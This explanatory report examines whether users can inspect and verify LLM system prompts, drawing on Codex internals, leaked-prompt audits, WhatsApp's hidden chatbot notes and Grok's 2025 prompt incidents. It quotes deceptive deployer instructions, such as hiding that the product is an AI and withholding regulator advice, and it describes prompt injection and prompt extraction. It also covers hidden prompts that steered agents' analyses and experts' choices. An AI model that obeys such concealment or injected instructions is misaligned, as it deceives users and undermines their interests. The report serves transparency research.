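# Transparency of System-Level Instructions: Can Users Inspect, Audit and Verify a Language Model's Active Configuration?

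## What is a model's active configuration, and what does inspecting it involve?

A large language model is a program that takes text and produces a likely continuation, one small piece at a time. Products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok let people use such a model through a chat window, which shows the user's messages and the model's answers, but much else shapes those answers. The company running the product puts its own text before the user's, adds more during the conversation, chooses which version of the model will answer, and sets several numbers that control how the answer is generated. The active configuration is everything besides the user's message that shapes a given answer.

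The best-known part of a model's active configuration is the system prompt, the text that a developer or deployer places before the user's messages to set the model's role, rules and tone. A deployer is a company that builds a product on a model, often somebody else's. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) report in *Who Controls the Conversation?* that most providers keep these texts confidential and instruct their models not to reveal them, though some have begun to publish part of them. They add that this secrecy may lead users to attribute behaviour to the model itself when it comes from a line in the system prompt.

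### From a typed message to an answer

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), explains in unusual detail how the company's programming agent, Codex, works. Codex is software that lets a model run commands and edit files as well as write replies. When the user presses enter, the software gathers all the text it will send to the model. This text, including the parts the user does not see, is called the context. A server converts it into tokens, numbers that stand for words or fragments of words. The model then produces new tokens, which the server turns back into text.

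The model may return a reply or a tool call, which is a request that the software do something, such as list the files in a folder. After a tool call, the software performs the action, adds the output to the context and queries the model again. This can happen hundreds of times before the model replies. Codex sends the whole conversation with each request, so apart from its training, the model can use only what is in the context at that moment.

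### The layers

A model's active configuration starts with the choice of model, which the user does not always make. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, ChatGPT in 2025 used a real-time router to send sensitive parts of conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to a different model from the one selected. Usage limits can also force a switch. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of the company's announcements, includes a 29 October 2026 change that made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering. On the paid Plus and Pro plans, the change applied only to the model that ChatGPT can fall back on after a subscriber reaches the GPT-6 message limit, so a subscriber could get both styles in the same afternoon.

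The next components are the system prompt and the developer instructions. OpenAI distinguishes between the two. It writes the system message, and application developers write the developer message. Elsewhere, "system prompt" often covers both. Either can change quickly because editing the text requires no retraining.

Tool descriptions are also text, and they tell the model each tool's name, what it does and which inputs it accepts. Users can connect outside tools to Codex through MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to a model in a standard format. Bolin notes that such a server can change its list of tools during a conversation.

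Memory and retrieved text come next, including notes saved from earlier chats, search results and the contents of files. Some of this is added automatically. For example, the version of Codex that runs inside a code editor adds the list of open files and any text the user has selected, according to OpenAI's documentation.

Inserted instructions are text that the provider's software adds during the conversation, after the system prompt. If a user changes Codex's permissions halfway through, the software appends a message with the new rules and leaves the old message in place, so the context contains both the superseded rules and the current ones. The software keeps the old message because the server can reuse earlier computation only if the beginning of the context stays identical.

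Sampling temperature works differently. At each step the model computes a score *z* for every token it might produce next, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

*T* is the temperature. If one candidate scores 2 points higher than another, it is about 7 times as likely to be chosen at a temperature of 1, about 55 times as likely at 0.5, and less than 3 times as likely at 2. Temperature is applied after the model has scored the candidates, so its value is not part of the model's input.

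Reasoning effort controls how long a model works before it answers. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI lowered two of ChatGPT's thinking-time settings and also lowered a third, "Extended", by mistake. It restored Extended on 4 February. For more than three weeks, people who picked Extended got less reasoning effort than before under the same label.

The last part of the configuration consists of the layers around the model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists monitoring and policy enforcement among the parts of the product outside the model, and says the model rarely has information about which safeguards exist there. A filter that blocks a finished answer can change what the user receives without changing the context.

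### Inside and outside the context

These layers fall into two groups, and much of what anyone can learn about a setting depends on which group it belongs to. System prompts, developer instructions, tool descriptions, memories and inserted instructions are text in the context, so the model can read them and could, in principle, repeat them. Temperature, routing, outside filters and numerical precision (how finely the server represents the numbers inside the model) are not in the context unless someone writes them there.

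A model sometimes receives text that the developer using it did not write and cannot see. In August 2025 the software developer Simon Willison asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API, the interface that programmers use, and got the right answer. A model has no clock, so the date must have come from text that Willison had not supplied. When he added a system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the date in French, which showed that his prompt had been added to the hidden text and had not replaced it.

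Another user, Tommy Hughes, extracted what looked like the rest of that text. It contained the date, a desired "oververbosity" of 3 on a scale of 1 to 10, and an unexplained "Juice" value of 64. Willison could not confirm that the copy was accurate but suspected it was. When asked about its oververbosity setting, GPT-5 gave a value of about 3 out of 10. A model guessing at a concise default might well answer 3 too, so the match supports the copy's accuracy but doesn't prove it. If the copy is genuine, GPT-5 could report its verbosity setting because OpenAI had written it where the model could read it. A temperature setting that isn't written down leaves the model at most indirect evidence, in the words it has already produced.

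### One request, assembled

Bolin's example is the request "Add an architecture diagram to the README.md" (a README is the file that introduces a software project). The table below lists, in order, what is sent to the model with this request, followed by the settings that apply without being sent to the model. "User" means someone willing to read the settings files and the public source code, since the screen does not show most of this.

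| Part | Who writes it | Visible to |
|---|---|---|
| System message | OpenAI, on its server | Model |
| Tool definitions: run a command, update a plan, search the web, any connected tools | OpenAI and outside toolmakers | Both, for the most part |
| Base instructions for the chosen model | OpenAI, unless the user substitutes a file | Both |
| Permissions: writable folders, when to ask first | OpenAI's template, filled in by the software | Both |
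| Developer instructions from the settings file (optional) | User | Both |
| Standing instructions from several sources (optional) | Whoever wrote those files | Both |
| Current folder and command shell | The software | Both |
| The seven-word request | User | Both |
| Choice of model | User, or a default | User; the model only if some text names it |
| Temperature and numerical precision | OpenAI | Neither |
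| Monitoring and filters | OpenAI | Neither |

The first eight rows make up the text, and the user typed one of them. The tool definitions need the hedge because Codex sends only a brief entry for web search, and OpenAI's server decides how to present it to the model. The request then grows. In Bolin's example, the model issues a command to read the README, and the software appends the command, its output and a record of the model's reasoning to the request. That record includes a short summary the user can read and an encrypted version that only OpenAI's server can open. The user's machine stores the encrypted version and sends it back with the next request.

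Users can see much of Codex's configuration because OpenAI publishes the program's code. In a closed chat product, most of the entries marked "Both" would be visible only to the model.

### Whose instruction wins

Instructions in one context can conflict, so companies train their models to rank them. Since September 2025, OpenAI's ranking has been, from highest to lowest, Root, System, Developer, User and Guideline. Root rules are set out in the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Guidelines are defaults, such as tone, that a user can shift without giving an explicit order. No user can lift the rule against helping to build a bomb, but a user who asks to be roasted should generally get a roasting, because the default against abuse ranks below the request.

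Tool outputs come last in the ranking that Neumann and colleagues reproduce from earlier research, below user messages and the model's own earlier outputs. In their example, a web page contains an instruction to ignore previous instructions and email the conversation to an attacker, and the model should continue with the user's question instead. Since October 2025, OpenAI's version lets a model treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority when this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects.

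OpenAI revised the Spec again on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new text with the old and found them philosophically and practically similar.

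All of this describes how models should behave. OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, partly because training lags behind revisions and partly because training sometimes teaches the wrong thing. So someone who has read every instruction in a context and knows the official ranking still has to read the model's answer to see which instruction it followed.

### Inspect, audit, verify: the Codex end-of-turn prompts

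Inspecting a configuration means reading its text. Auditing it means judging that text against a standard, such as a law or the company's own policy. Verifying it means establishing that the text was complete and in effect for a particular answer. A feature of Codex shows how much these three tasks, which people often confuse, can differ.

The /goal command gives Codex an objective to pursue until it succeeds or uses up its token budget. Willison (2026) observed in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* that the feature seemed to rely mainly on two prompts that the software inserts automatically at the end of a turn, which runs from a message to the agent's final reply. According to OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*, this happens only when the turn is over, no user input is waiting, and the goal is active and within budget. The software then starts a new turn by itself. If Codex makes no tool call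 during that turn, the software does not automatically start another, which prevents Codex from looping without making progress.

A Chinese-language study of the source code, *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*, quotes the inserted text. The first prompt, continuation.md, tells the model to keep the full objective intact and not to redefine success around a smaller task. The model must also treat completion as unproven until it has checked the actual state of the work, and it may not declare the goal blocked until the same obstacle has come up in at least three consecutive turns. The prompt also lists the tokens used and remaining, another case of software writing an outside quantity into the context. When the token budget runs out, the software inserts the second prompt, budget_limit.md, which tells the model to start nothing new, summarise its progress and leave the user a clear next step.

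The software wraps this text in a goal label and inserts it as a hidden message with the role "user", although OpenAI wrote all of it except the objective, so a message's role does not reliably show who wrote it. A programmer's note in *codex-rs*, a public mirror of the code, records a similar choice for a related feature, whose continuation prompts moved from hidden developer messages to user messages to match how OpenAI had trained the model.

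Inspecting these prompts is easy, since anyone can open the files. Auditing them requires a standard, and OpenAI's guide can serve as one. Both the guide and the prompt require evidence before the model marks a goal complete. But according to the guide, the model can only start a goal or mark it complete, while the code also lets it mark a goal blocked. The two probably describe different versions of the program, which gives an auditor a reason to ask which version a user was running. OpenAI's *code-review-context*, a rule for reviewing changes to Codex, requires programmers to cap the size of every inserted fragment and define them all in one part of the code, so an auditor knows where to look for the others.

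Verification is much harder, even here. The files in the repository are templates, and the message the model received depends on the installed version and the numbers filled in. When the context grows too large in a long conversation, Codex replaces it with a shorter, partly encrypted substitute, a process called compaction. According to OpenAI's documentation, compaction discards details that seem less relevant, and the user cannot open the encrypted part to check whether an earlier instruction is still there. A user could therefore read the correct version of the correct file and still not know whether its text was in force for a later answer. Recording everything Codex sends would show the outgoing text, apart from the encrypted part, but not the system message, which OpenAI's server adds after the request leaves the user's machine.

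## What do hidden instructions say, and how much do they change?

Anyone can read Codex's template files, but the system prompts of most commercial products are private. Outsiders know them mainly because people have got models to repeat them and posted the results online. Several public collections on GitHub hold hundreds of pages of these prompts, some leaked and some disclosed by the companies. In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (July 2026) took the prompts of 88 commercial products from six of these collections and judged them sentence by sentence. The products include 37 general chatbots and 25 coding assistants. The rest are autonomous agents, search tools and specialised products such as Notion AI.

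### The AISPA audit

The auditors labelled spans of text, each usually one sentence long and giving one instruction. They marked each relevant span as protective of users or problematic for them, under one or more of eight dimensions: openness about being an AI, truthfulness, privacy, safe use of tools, respect for the user's own choices, handling of unsafe requests, prevention of harm, and fairness. They left out instructions that only define what the product does. For example, the audit excludes an instruction to store user preferences with a memory tool but includes a clause forbidding the model to store private information there.

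The labelling took three rounds. First, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 read each prompt once per dimension and marked anything that might be relevant. Six trained annotators then checked its proposals, rejected those that the text didn't support, and could add spans it had missed. On a practice set of 20 spans, the annotators' average pairwise agreement was 0.933. Finally, three experts decided the labels together and kept a "problematic" label only if all three agreed. Lin and colleagues chose this rule because a wrong accusation could damage a product's reputation, so their count of problematic instructions is probably too low. The experts set aside another 29 spans as a grey area, including "Never end or suggest ending the conversation."

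Of the 88 products, 87 had at least one protective instruction, but only 21 (23.9%) had them in all eight dimensions, and 14 of those 21 were general chatbots. Thirty-four products (38.6%) had at least one problematic instruction. Only 74 of the 2,420 labels were problematic, or about two per affected product, usually in a prompt that otherwise mostly protects the user.

Some of the 74 are blunt. One prompt reads "NEVER say you are an AI language model or an assistant." Another, written in the model's voice, reads "I cleverly steer the conversation in a new direction without the user asking." A third instructs the model to ignore any order to run a trigger that makes no sense, and adds "DO NOT tell the user about it".

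Other violations are more debatable. Products most often failed to respect the user's choices (18.2%), which Lin and colleagues attribute largely to agents and coding assistants instructed to carry out planned actions without asking first. Many programmers want a coding agent to work that way. The 38.6% therefore includes both products that hide being an AI and products that skip a confirmation step.

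The share of products with a problematic instruction peaked at 67% in the first quarter of 2025, fell to 19% by the third and rose to 29% in the fourth. These figures compare different products released at different times. The 84 products are spread over 2024 and the four quarters of 2025, which averages about 17 per group, so one product changes a group's figure by roughly six points. The fall from 67% is too large to be explained by a few products, but the rise at the end of the year could come from just a couple.

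Prompts also grew, from about 9,000 characters on average in 2024 to over 30,000 by the end of 2025, while the average number of protective entries rose from 15.0 to 38.4. Lin and colleagues take the added entries as a sign that developers are paying more attention to users. But the number of protective entries per thousand characters fell from about 1.7 to under 1.3, so much of the increase may just reflect longer prompts.

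### How much weight the audit can bear

Anthropic ranked first among the companies in the audit, averaging 62.3 protective and 0.1 problematic entries per product. Venice ranked last and was the only company whose prompts had more problematic entries (3.0) than protective ones (2.0). xAI's main Grok prompts had six problematic entries in Grok-2, none in Grok-4 and two in Grok-4.2.

Claude, an Anthropic model, made the first-pass labels in a study that ranks Anthropic first. People reviewed every label afterwards, and nothing in the published results points to favouritism. Still, the reviewers started from Claude's proposals, so they had to spot any bad lines Claude missed in its own prompts without help. Repeating the first pass with another company's model would have been an easy check. Longer prompts also have an advantage in the ranking, which counts protective entries without adjusting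 for prompt size. The Claude Opus 4.6 prompt in the audit is 102,000 characters long, over three times the late-2025 average.

The size of the dataset is unclear. The abstract gives 3,249 instructions, while the results section gives 2,420 entries drawn from 1,818 distinct spans. An entry is one span under one dimension, so a sentence about both privacy and honesty makes two entries, but this doesn't explain the figure of 3,249, which may come from an earlier stage of the review. The percentages above are all based on the smaller dataset.

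Lin and colleagues also examined whether the texts are genuine. They asked the people who run the collections how they check their material, and the collectors described repeating each extraction in separate chats to rule out text that the model had made up. Lin and colleagues then compared copies of the same product's prompt across collections. They found a second copy for 50 of the 88 prompts, and in 22 cases the overlap exceeded 70%. For the 38 prompts without a second copy, the only evidence that they are genuine is the collector's word.

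A low overlap doesn't show that a text is fake. The overlap score is twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of the two texts, so it falls when one text is much longer than the other. Another collection's copy of the Claude Opus 4.6 prompt has 237,000 characters because it includes the tool descriptions. Even if it contained the shorter copy word for word, the score would be only 60%. A high overlap is evidence that the text is authentic, but it doesn't show that the company still uses it. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this, and they note that the collections probably over-represent products whose prompts are easy to extract.

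The audit's biggest limit is that it examined only the text of the instructions and did not test the products. A model may ignore a bad instruction. Around 40% of the products had no protective instruction on unsafe requests, but a model can still refuse such requests because of its training. Lin and colleagues' proposal that independent auditors certify prompts before release would have the same limit unless the auditors also tested what the model does.

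### WhatsApp's help pages

Another set of hidden instructions came to light in October 2026. They were in the source code of WhatsApp's public help pages, so no one had to extract them from a model, but browsers didn't display them. Saltman (2026), in *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator*, describes reading all 545 pages linked from the help centre and finding 102 hidden blocks on 80 of them. Saltman founded Redact, which sells software for deleting personal data and so has a commercial interest in the subject. But the Internet Archive's copy of the account-deletion page from 9 October also contains the hidden text, and its copy from 18 October does not. According to InternetUA's *Скандальний злив коду* (2026), reporters at WIRED checked the archived code themselves.

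Most of the blocks were routine, such as notes on paid plans or on which page answers which question. At least one protected users by telling the chatbot never to suggest entering a false age. Two stood out. The first concerned people who can't delete their account because they have lost their phone or number. The chatbot was to explain that WhatsApp removes inactive accounts after a waiting period, but was also instructed, "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority." Under the second, once a user mentioned a lawyer, a court or legal action, the chatbot was not to cite privacy laws such as the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, even if the user brought them up.

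WhatsApp told WIRED that the notes were instructions for its support chatbot and that a bug, since fixed, had exposed them. A spokesperson said the company wants its chatbots to give advice about WhatsApp and "not to offer legal advice". That explanation fits the second note fairly well, which also directs users to a qualified lawyer, but it fits the first badly. As The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (2026) points out, WhatsApp's own privacy policy for Europe tells users they can complain to a data protection authority, and the chatbot could have repeated that sentence without giving legal advice.

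Nobody outside the company knows whether the chatbot followed these notes, because Redact read the instructions and not the chatbot's answers. KIberblick's *WhatsApp-Bot sollte Aufsicht verschweigen* (2026) gives the label on the blocks as "HelpContentGalaxyLLMInclude", which suggests that WhatsApp's software fed them to the chatbot as retrieved text, along with the help pages. If so, someone who read only an exact copy of the chatbot's system prompt might not have found either note.

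### Moving information into the system prompt

To measure the effect of a line in the system prompt, researchers have to vary the line and compare the model's answers. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) did this with information about who the user is. It tested a larger and a smaller model from each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using 50 descriptions of people, such as "Christian", "socialist" or "union leader", based mostly on the categories that European law treats as sensitive.

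Each model answered under five conditions. One gave no information about the user. Two stated the user's identity, one in the system prompt ("You are talking to...") and one in the user's message ("I am..."). The last two hinted at it through the person's tastes, habits and values, again one in the system prompt and one in the user's message. The temperature was 0 throughout to keep randomness out of the comparison.

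In the first experiment the models wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups for each of the 50 audiences, or 2,500 descriptions per model and condition. A separate program, a sentiment classifier, scored how negative each text was. For every described group *j*, the researchers then took the gap between the audience *i* that got the most negative description and the one that got the least negative:

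B(j) = max s(i, j) − min s(i, j), with both taken over all audiences *i*

Here *s(i, j)* is the negativity score. If a model's description of centrists scored 0.7 when written for a socialist, 0.1 when written for a centrist, and somewhere in between for every other audience, B would be 0.6. Averaging B over the 50 groups gives one number per condition. The table shows the system-prompt average minus the user-message average when the identity was stated outright.

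| Company | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −0.003 (GPT-4o mini) | 0.127 (GPT-4o) |
| Anthropic | 0.227 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 0.335 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| Google | 0.062 (Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B) | 0.197 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |

In five of the six models, descriptions varied more with the audience when the identity was in the system prompt, and the difference was bigger in the larger models. GPT-4o mini showed practically no difference. When hints replaced stated identities, the effects were mostly weaker, and the small Gemini model's effect became negative (−0.041).

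Claude 3.5 Sonnet's descriptions of centrists illustrate these numbers. When the system prompt identified the user as a nationalist, the model wrote that centrists "lack the courage and conviction to take a firm stand". When it identified the user as a socialist, the model described centrists as people who prop up an unequal status quo. When the same identities appeared in the user's message instead, the model gave both users nearly the same neutral paragraph, describing centrists as people who draw ideas from left and right.

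The experiment changed the wording of the prompt along with its position. The system-prompt version named the user's identity and also instructed the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity", a line the user-message version lacked. A model that wrote a socialist's view of centrists may have been following that extra instruction, so these results can't show how much of the 0.335 comes from position alone. The measure is also sensitive to outliers, since two extreme descriptions out of 50 determine each B.

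For the second experiment, Neumann and colleagues wrote 40 scenarios in which the model had to rank four cases by priority, for instance patients waiting for an organ. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. If there are no ties, τ is the number of pairs of cases that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the transplant patients A, B, C, D when the user's message identified the user as Black. When the system prompt gave this information instead, the model ranked them A, C, B, D and switched into a caricature of Black American speech. Only B and C changed order, so five of the six pairs match and τ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

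When identities were stated, the system prompt moved the rankings further from the no-information baseline than the user's message did in every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku. When identities were only hinted at, the larger models reacted more to the user's message. All six models date from 2024, and companies have since replaced them, so the sizes of these effects may well have changed. Still, the study shows that a user's own message and a hidden line about that user can lead to different answers, including different decisions about who comes first.

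### Tilting an agent's analysis

A model that analyses data makes many choices, such as which variables to adjust for, that its final report may barely mention. Three studies from 2026 measured whether a belief placed in the prompt affects those choices, and their results conflict.

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports that giving coding agents a prior belief shifted their analyses toward that belief, even though the researchers didn't ask for any particular result. Agents with different beliefs tried different analyses, then tended to pick a final one that agreed with their initial belief.

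*Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) measured how much a model's conclusions changed with the prompt. GLM-5.2 estimated the effect of an exposure on disease under two framings, one in line with prior expectations and one opposed to them. When the prompt left the method open, the model's conclusions under the two framings differed by 88 percentage points. The gap fell to 72 points when the prompt named the quantity to estimate. It fell to 54, still more than half the original gap, when the prompt also identified the variables that came after the exposure, which can hide part of the effect if the model adjusts for them.

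By contrast, *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) found no detectable shift when two coding agents were given an anti-immigration belief before analysing social science data. Their average estimates moved from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, while human researchers' estimates had shifted with their own attitudes to immigration. Differences between the models or in how the belief was worded seem likelier to explain this result than a lack of room to choose, since the comparison covered 193 separate analytical decisions. None of the three studies settles the question, so for now nobody can tell from a biased instruction how much it will bias the analysis.

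### Experts working with a slanted agent

A slanted prompt might matter less in practice because people check what agents produce. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial that tested whether experts still make the important decisions themselves. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, spend about an hour analysing data with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. They had to estimate an advisory programme's effect on a fictional farming cooperative, then recommend whether to expand or end the programme.

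Participants faced four decisions, each with two defensible options. Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026) lists them: whether to measure yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, which of two comparison methods to use, whether to cover all member farms or only enrolled ones, and whether to weight farms equally or by production. For each participant and decision, a coin flip determined which option a hidden system prompt told the agent to favour. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the prompt also told the agent to stay honest, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly supported the other option.

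Participants chose the agent's side 86% of the time. A coin flip decided that side, so someone who ignored the agent would have matched it about 50% of the time. The paper's main estimate, 72 percentage points, is the same result measured differently. If people follow the agent 86% of the time whichever option it favours, 86% pick option A when the agent favours A and 14% pick it when the agent favours B, a difference of 72 percentage points.

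Much of this was probably not persuasion in the usual sense. In 77% of the decisions, the agent gave its view before the participant had taken a position, and in 39% the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But when the agent disagreed with people who had already taken a side, 60% of them switched.

The direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and not statistically significant (p = 0.069). Herdağdelen and colleagues warn against taking this as reassurance. In an exploratory analysis, the four coin flips on the earlier decisions were enough to predict 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

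The participants' accounts would not have helped an auditor much. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. None suspected that someone had assigned the agent its views.

The participants were experienced analysts, though new to farming data, and about a third had two years of professional experience or less. They worked on a single task with synthetic data. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. The agent was instructed to argue for one side, which is a stronger slant than most system prompts contain. No group could see the hidden prompt, so the trial measures how far people follow a slanted agent, but not whether showing them the slant would have made a difference.

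The researchers also ran the agent without an assigned side, and it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, KIberblick reports. This complicates the case for disclosure, because even an agent with nothing hidden in its prompt would have leaned in nearly the same direction for everyone, and an analyst who read the whole system prompt would have found no sign of it.

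## What do companies publish, and does it match what runs?

Some companies publish their system prompts, so users can read them without having to extract them from a model. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies twice a year, includes an indicator for system prompt transparency. It defines full transparency as releasing the exact prompts used in deployed systems, keeping version histories and explaining the main design decisions. On evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026, Anthropic and xAI published the prompts of their chat products. The other seven companies in the index (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud) published none for their deployed models.

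A year later, in July 2025, the Future of Life Institute examined seven companies and found that only the same two were publishing. Its Winter 2025 report covered eight companies and again found only those two.

The July 2025 edition noted a partial exception for DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu (now Z.ai). These companies had released their models' weights, the numbers that make up a model, so anyone could run one of the models with a system prompt of their own. That doesn't help someone chatting on DeepSeek's website, where DeepSeek chooses the prompt and doesn't disclose it.

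Companies are more open about coding agents, which the index's indicator leaves out. OpenAI doesn't publish its chat prompts, but it publishes the base instructions of its coding agent, Codex, along with the code. In December 2025 Willison listed several other agents with public code, including Google's Gemini CLI, Mistral's Vibe and Kimi CLI, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Vibe keeps its prompts in separate text files. Anthropic publishes its chat prompts but not those of its coding agent, Claude Code. Claude Code was closed at the time of Willison's list, though he had intercepted its system prompt two months earlier. xAI makes the code of its agent, Grok Build, public.

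| Company | Chat system prompt | Coding agent's code | Specification of intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published, with dated versions | Closed (Claude Code) | Constitution |
| OpenAI | Not published | Public (Codex) | Model Spec |
| xAI | Published, last updated in late 2025 | Public (Grok Build) | None |
| Google | Not published | Public (Gemini CLI) | None |
| Mistral | Not published | Public (Vibe) | None |

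The last column covers documents that describe how a company wants its models to behave, not the text that accompanies a user's message. OpenAI has its Model Spec, which is about 28,000 words long, and Anthropic has a constitution, which it rewrote in January 2026. Both companies use these documents in training. Meta has committed to publishing a specification but had not done so by June.

### What Anthropic's release notes cover

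Anthropic released the system prompt of Claude 3 as a one-off in March 2024 and has kept a public record of its system prompts since August of that year. By June 2026 the record held 25 versions of the prompts for 13 models. According to Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), the French page for one model, the record covers the main system prompt on claude.ai and in the iOS and Android apps. It doesn't cover the API, Claude Code or Claude Cowork, an agent for office work.

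Each version has a date, so readers can track changes. For example, the Opus 5 prompt of 24 July 2026 doesn't include voice mode in its list of ways to reach Claude, but the version of 9 November does. The later version, in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), also names six reminders and warnings, separate from the prompt, that Anthropic may send the model when a classifier (a program that sorts messages into categories) raises a flag or some other condition is met. Anthropic appends one of them, the long_conversation_reminder, to the user's own message. The section indicates roughly what one of these inserted instructions is for, but doesn't give the wording of any of them.

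According to the same prompt, Anthropic's safeguards redirect queries on some topics, so someone who has selected Claude Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 may get an answer from Opus 5 instead. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said this happened in under 5% of sessions on average. A user could therefore select Fable 5.2, read its published prompt, ask a question about computer security and receive an answer written under the Opus 5 prompt.

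The largest known gap concerns tools. Willison found in 2025 that the published prompts left out descriptions of the model's tools, and the Future of Life Institute reports that this was still true in 2026. *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) describes a case where the omission changes what a reader would conclude. The Fable 5 prompt let the model use a tool called end_conversation to end an abusive conversation after a single warning. The Fable 5.1 prompt doesn't mention the tool. When Willison had GPT-5.6 Luna summarise the differences, its summary listed the old procedure as replaced.

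But when Willison asked Fable 5.1 about the tool, the model said it was supposed to try to redirect the conversation several times, then give a clear warning, and end the chat only if the abuse continued. It said these rules came from blocks of text that follow the core prompt, depend on which features are switched on, and don't appear on the published page. This self-report could be wrong about where the rules came from. Still, the tool certainly existed under Fable 5, and a model is unlikely to invent such a specific procedure for a tool it no longer has. Anthropic had probably moved the instructions out of the published part of the context, so Luna's summary was probably wrong about the product, though accurate about the published text.

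Even the published part of the Fable 5.1 prompt is a template. It has a placeholder near the end, currentDateTime, which the software replaces with the actual date and time. This gap is harmless because anyone can guess what goes there.

### Grok in 2025

xAI began publishing its prompts after two scandals. In February 2025, users of X, Musk's social network, found that Grok had an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), the xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the instruction and blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without asking anyone. In a post he later deleted, Babuschkin also wrote, "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason", adding that users should be able to see what the company asks Grok to do. Users had in fact caught the instruction without any official publication.

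On 14 May 2025 somebody again changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X, and it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI called this an unauthorised modification that directed Grok to give a specific answer on a political topic. IT-Online reported that the company then promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could review every change. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that xAI also promised stricter internal checks, because whoever made the edit had bypassed the existing review process.

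The first serious test of the repository came in July, when the bot praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The table below combines xAI's account with the repository changes that Neumann and colleagues reproduce. A commit is a saved change to the files, with a date and an identifier.

| Date (2025) | What happened | In the published history? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July | xAI adds lines telling Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they are well substantiated | Yes |
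| 7 July, about 11 p.m. Pacific time | A software update adds an older set of instructions to what the bot receives | No |
| 8 July | Grok posts antisemitic messages, and xAI disables the bot after the update has been live for 16 hours | Not a prompt change |
| 9 July | xAI deletes the "politically incorrect" line | Yes, commit c5de4a1 |
| 12 July | xAI adds a similar line, again allowing politically incorrect answers if well substantiated | Yes, commit 82a9ce7 |
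| 15 July | xAI deletes a line on dry humour and vulgarity, and adds one requiring "independent analysis" | Yes, commit e6157db8 |

Reports differ slightly on the first and fourth dates. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) cites an expert who dates the first change to Monday 7 July, while NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) places it on the weekend and the deletion on Tuesday 8 July. Time zones could account for a day either way.

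Two days after xAI published a line encouraging politically incorrect claims, Grok was making antisemitic ones. The line was an obvious possible cause to people who followed the repository. NPR connected the behaviour to that line, and Willison's best guess was that this line and the one about biased media caused the problem.

On 12 July xAI blamed different text, naming three lines in an explanation quoted by Willison (2025). One told Grok that "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and the third to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these lines led the bot to set aside its core values to be engaging and to reinforce hate speech already present in a thread. Willison checked the history of the published prompts in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system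 prompt* and did not find the line about not being afraid to offend. A Verge article, *xAI explains the Grok Nazi meltdown*, also found that the blamed lines differed from those added a day earlier and from the prompt of the newer Grok 4.

xAI never explained why the text was missing, but its account suggests an answer. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company traced the problem to an update "upstream" of the bot that unexpectedly pulled in deprecated instructions, meaning old ones no longer intended for use. xAI may have retired them before it opened the repository in May. If so, the published file could have been a perfect copy of the prompt that xAI meant to use, and the software would still have added more text before the model received it.

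Willison urged xAI, which was updating the repository by hand, to update it automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt. That would fix late or forgotten updates, but it might not have caught the July text unless the system copied the full context as the model received it. Exporting the prompt file automatically would only have published the intended version sooner.

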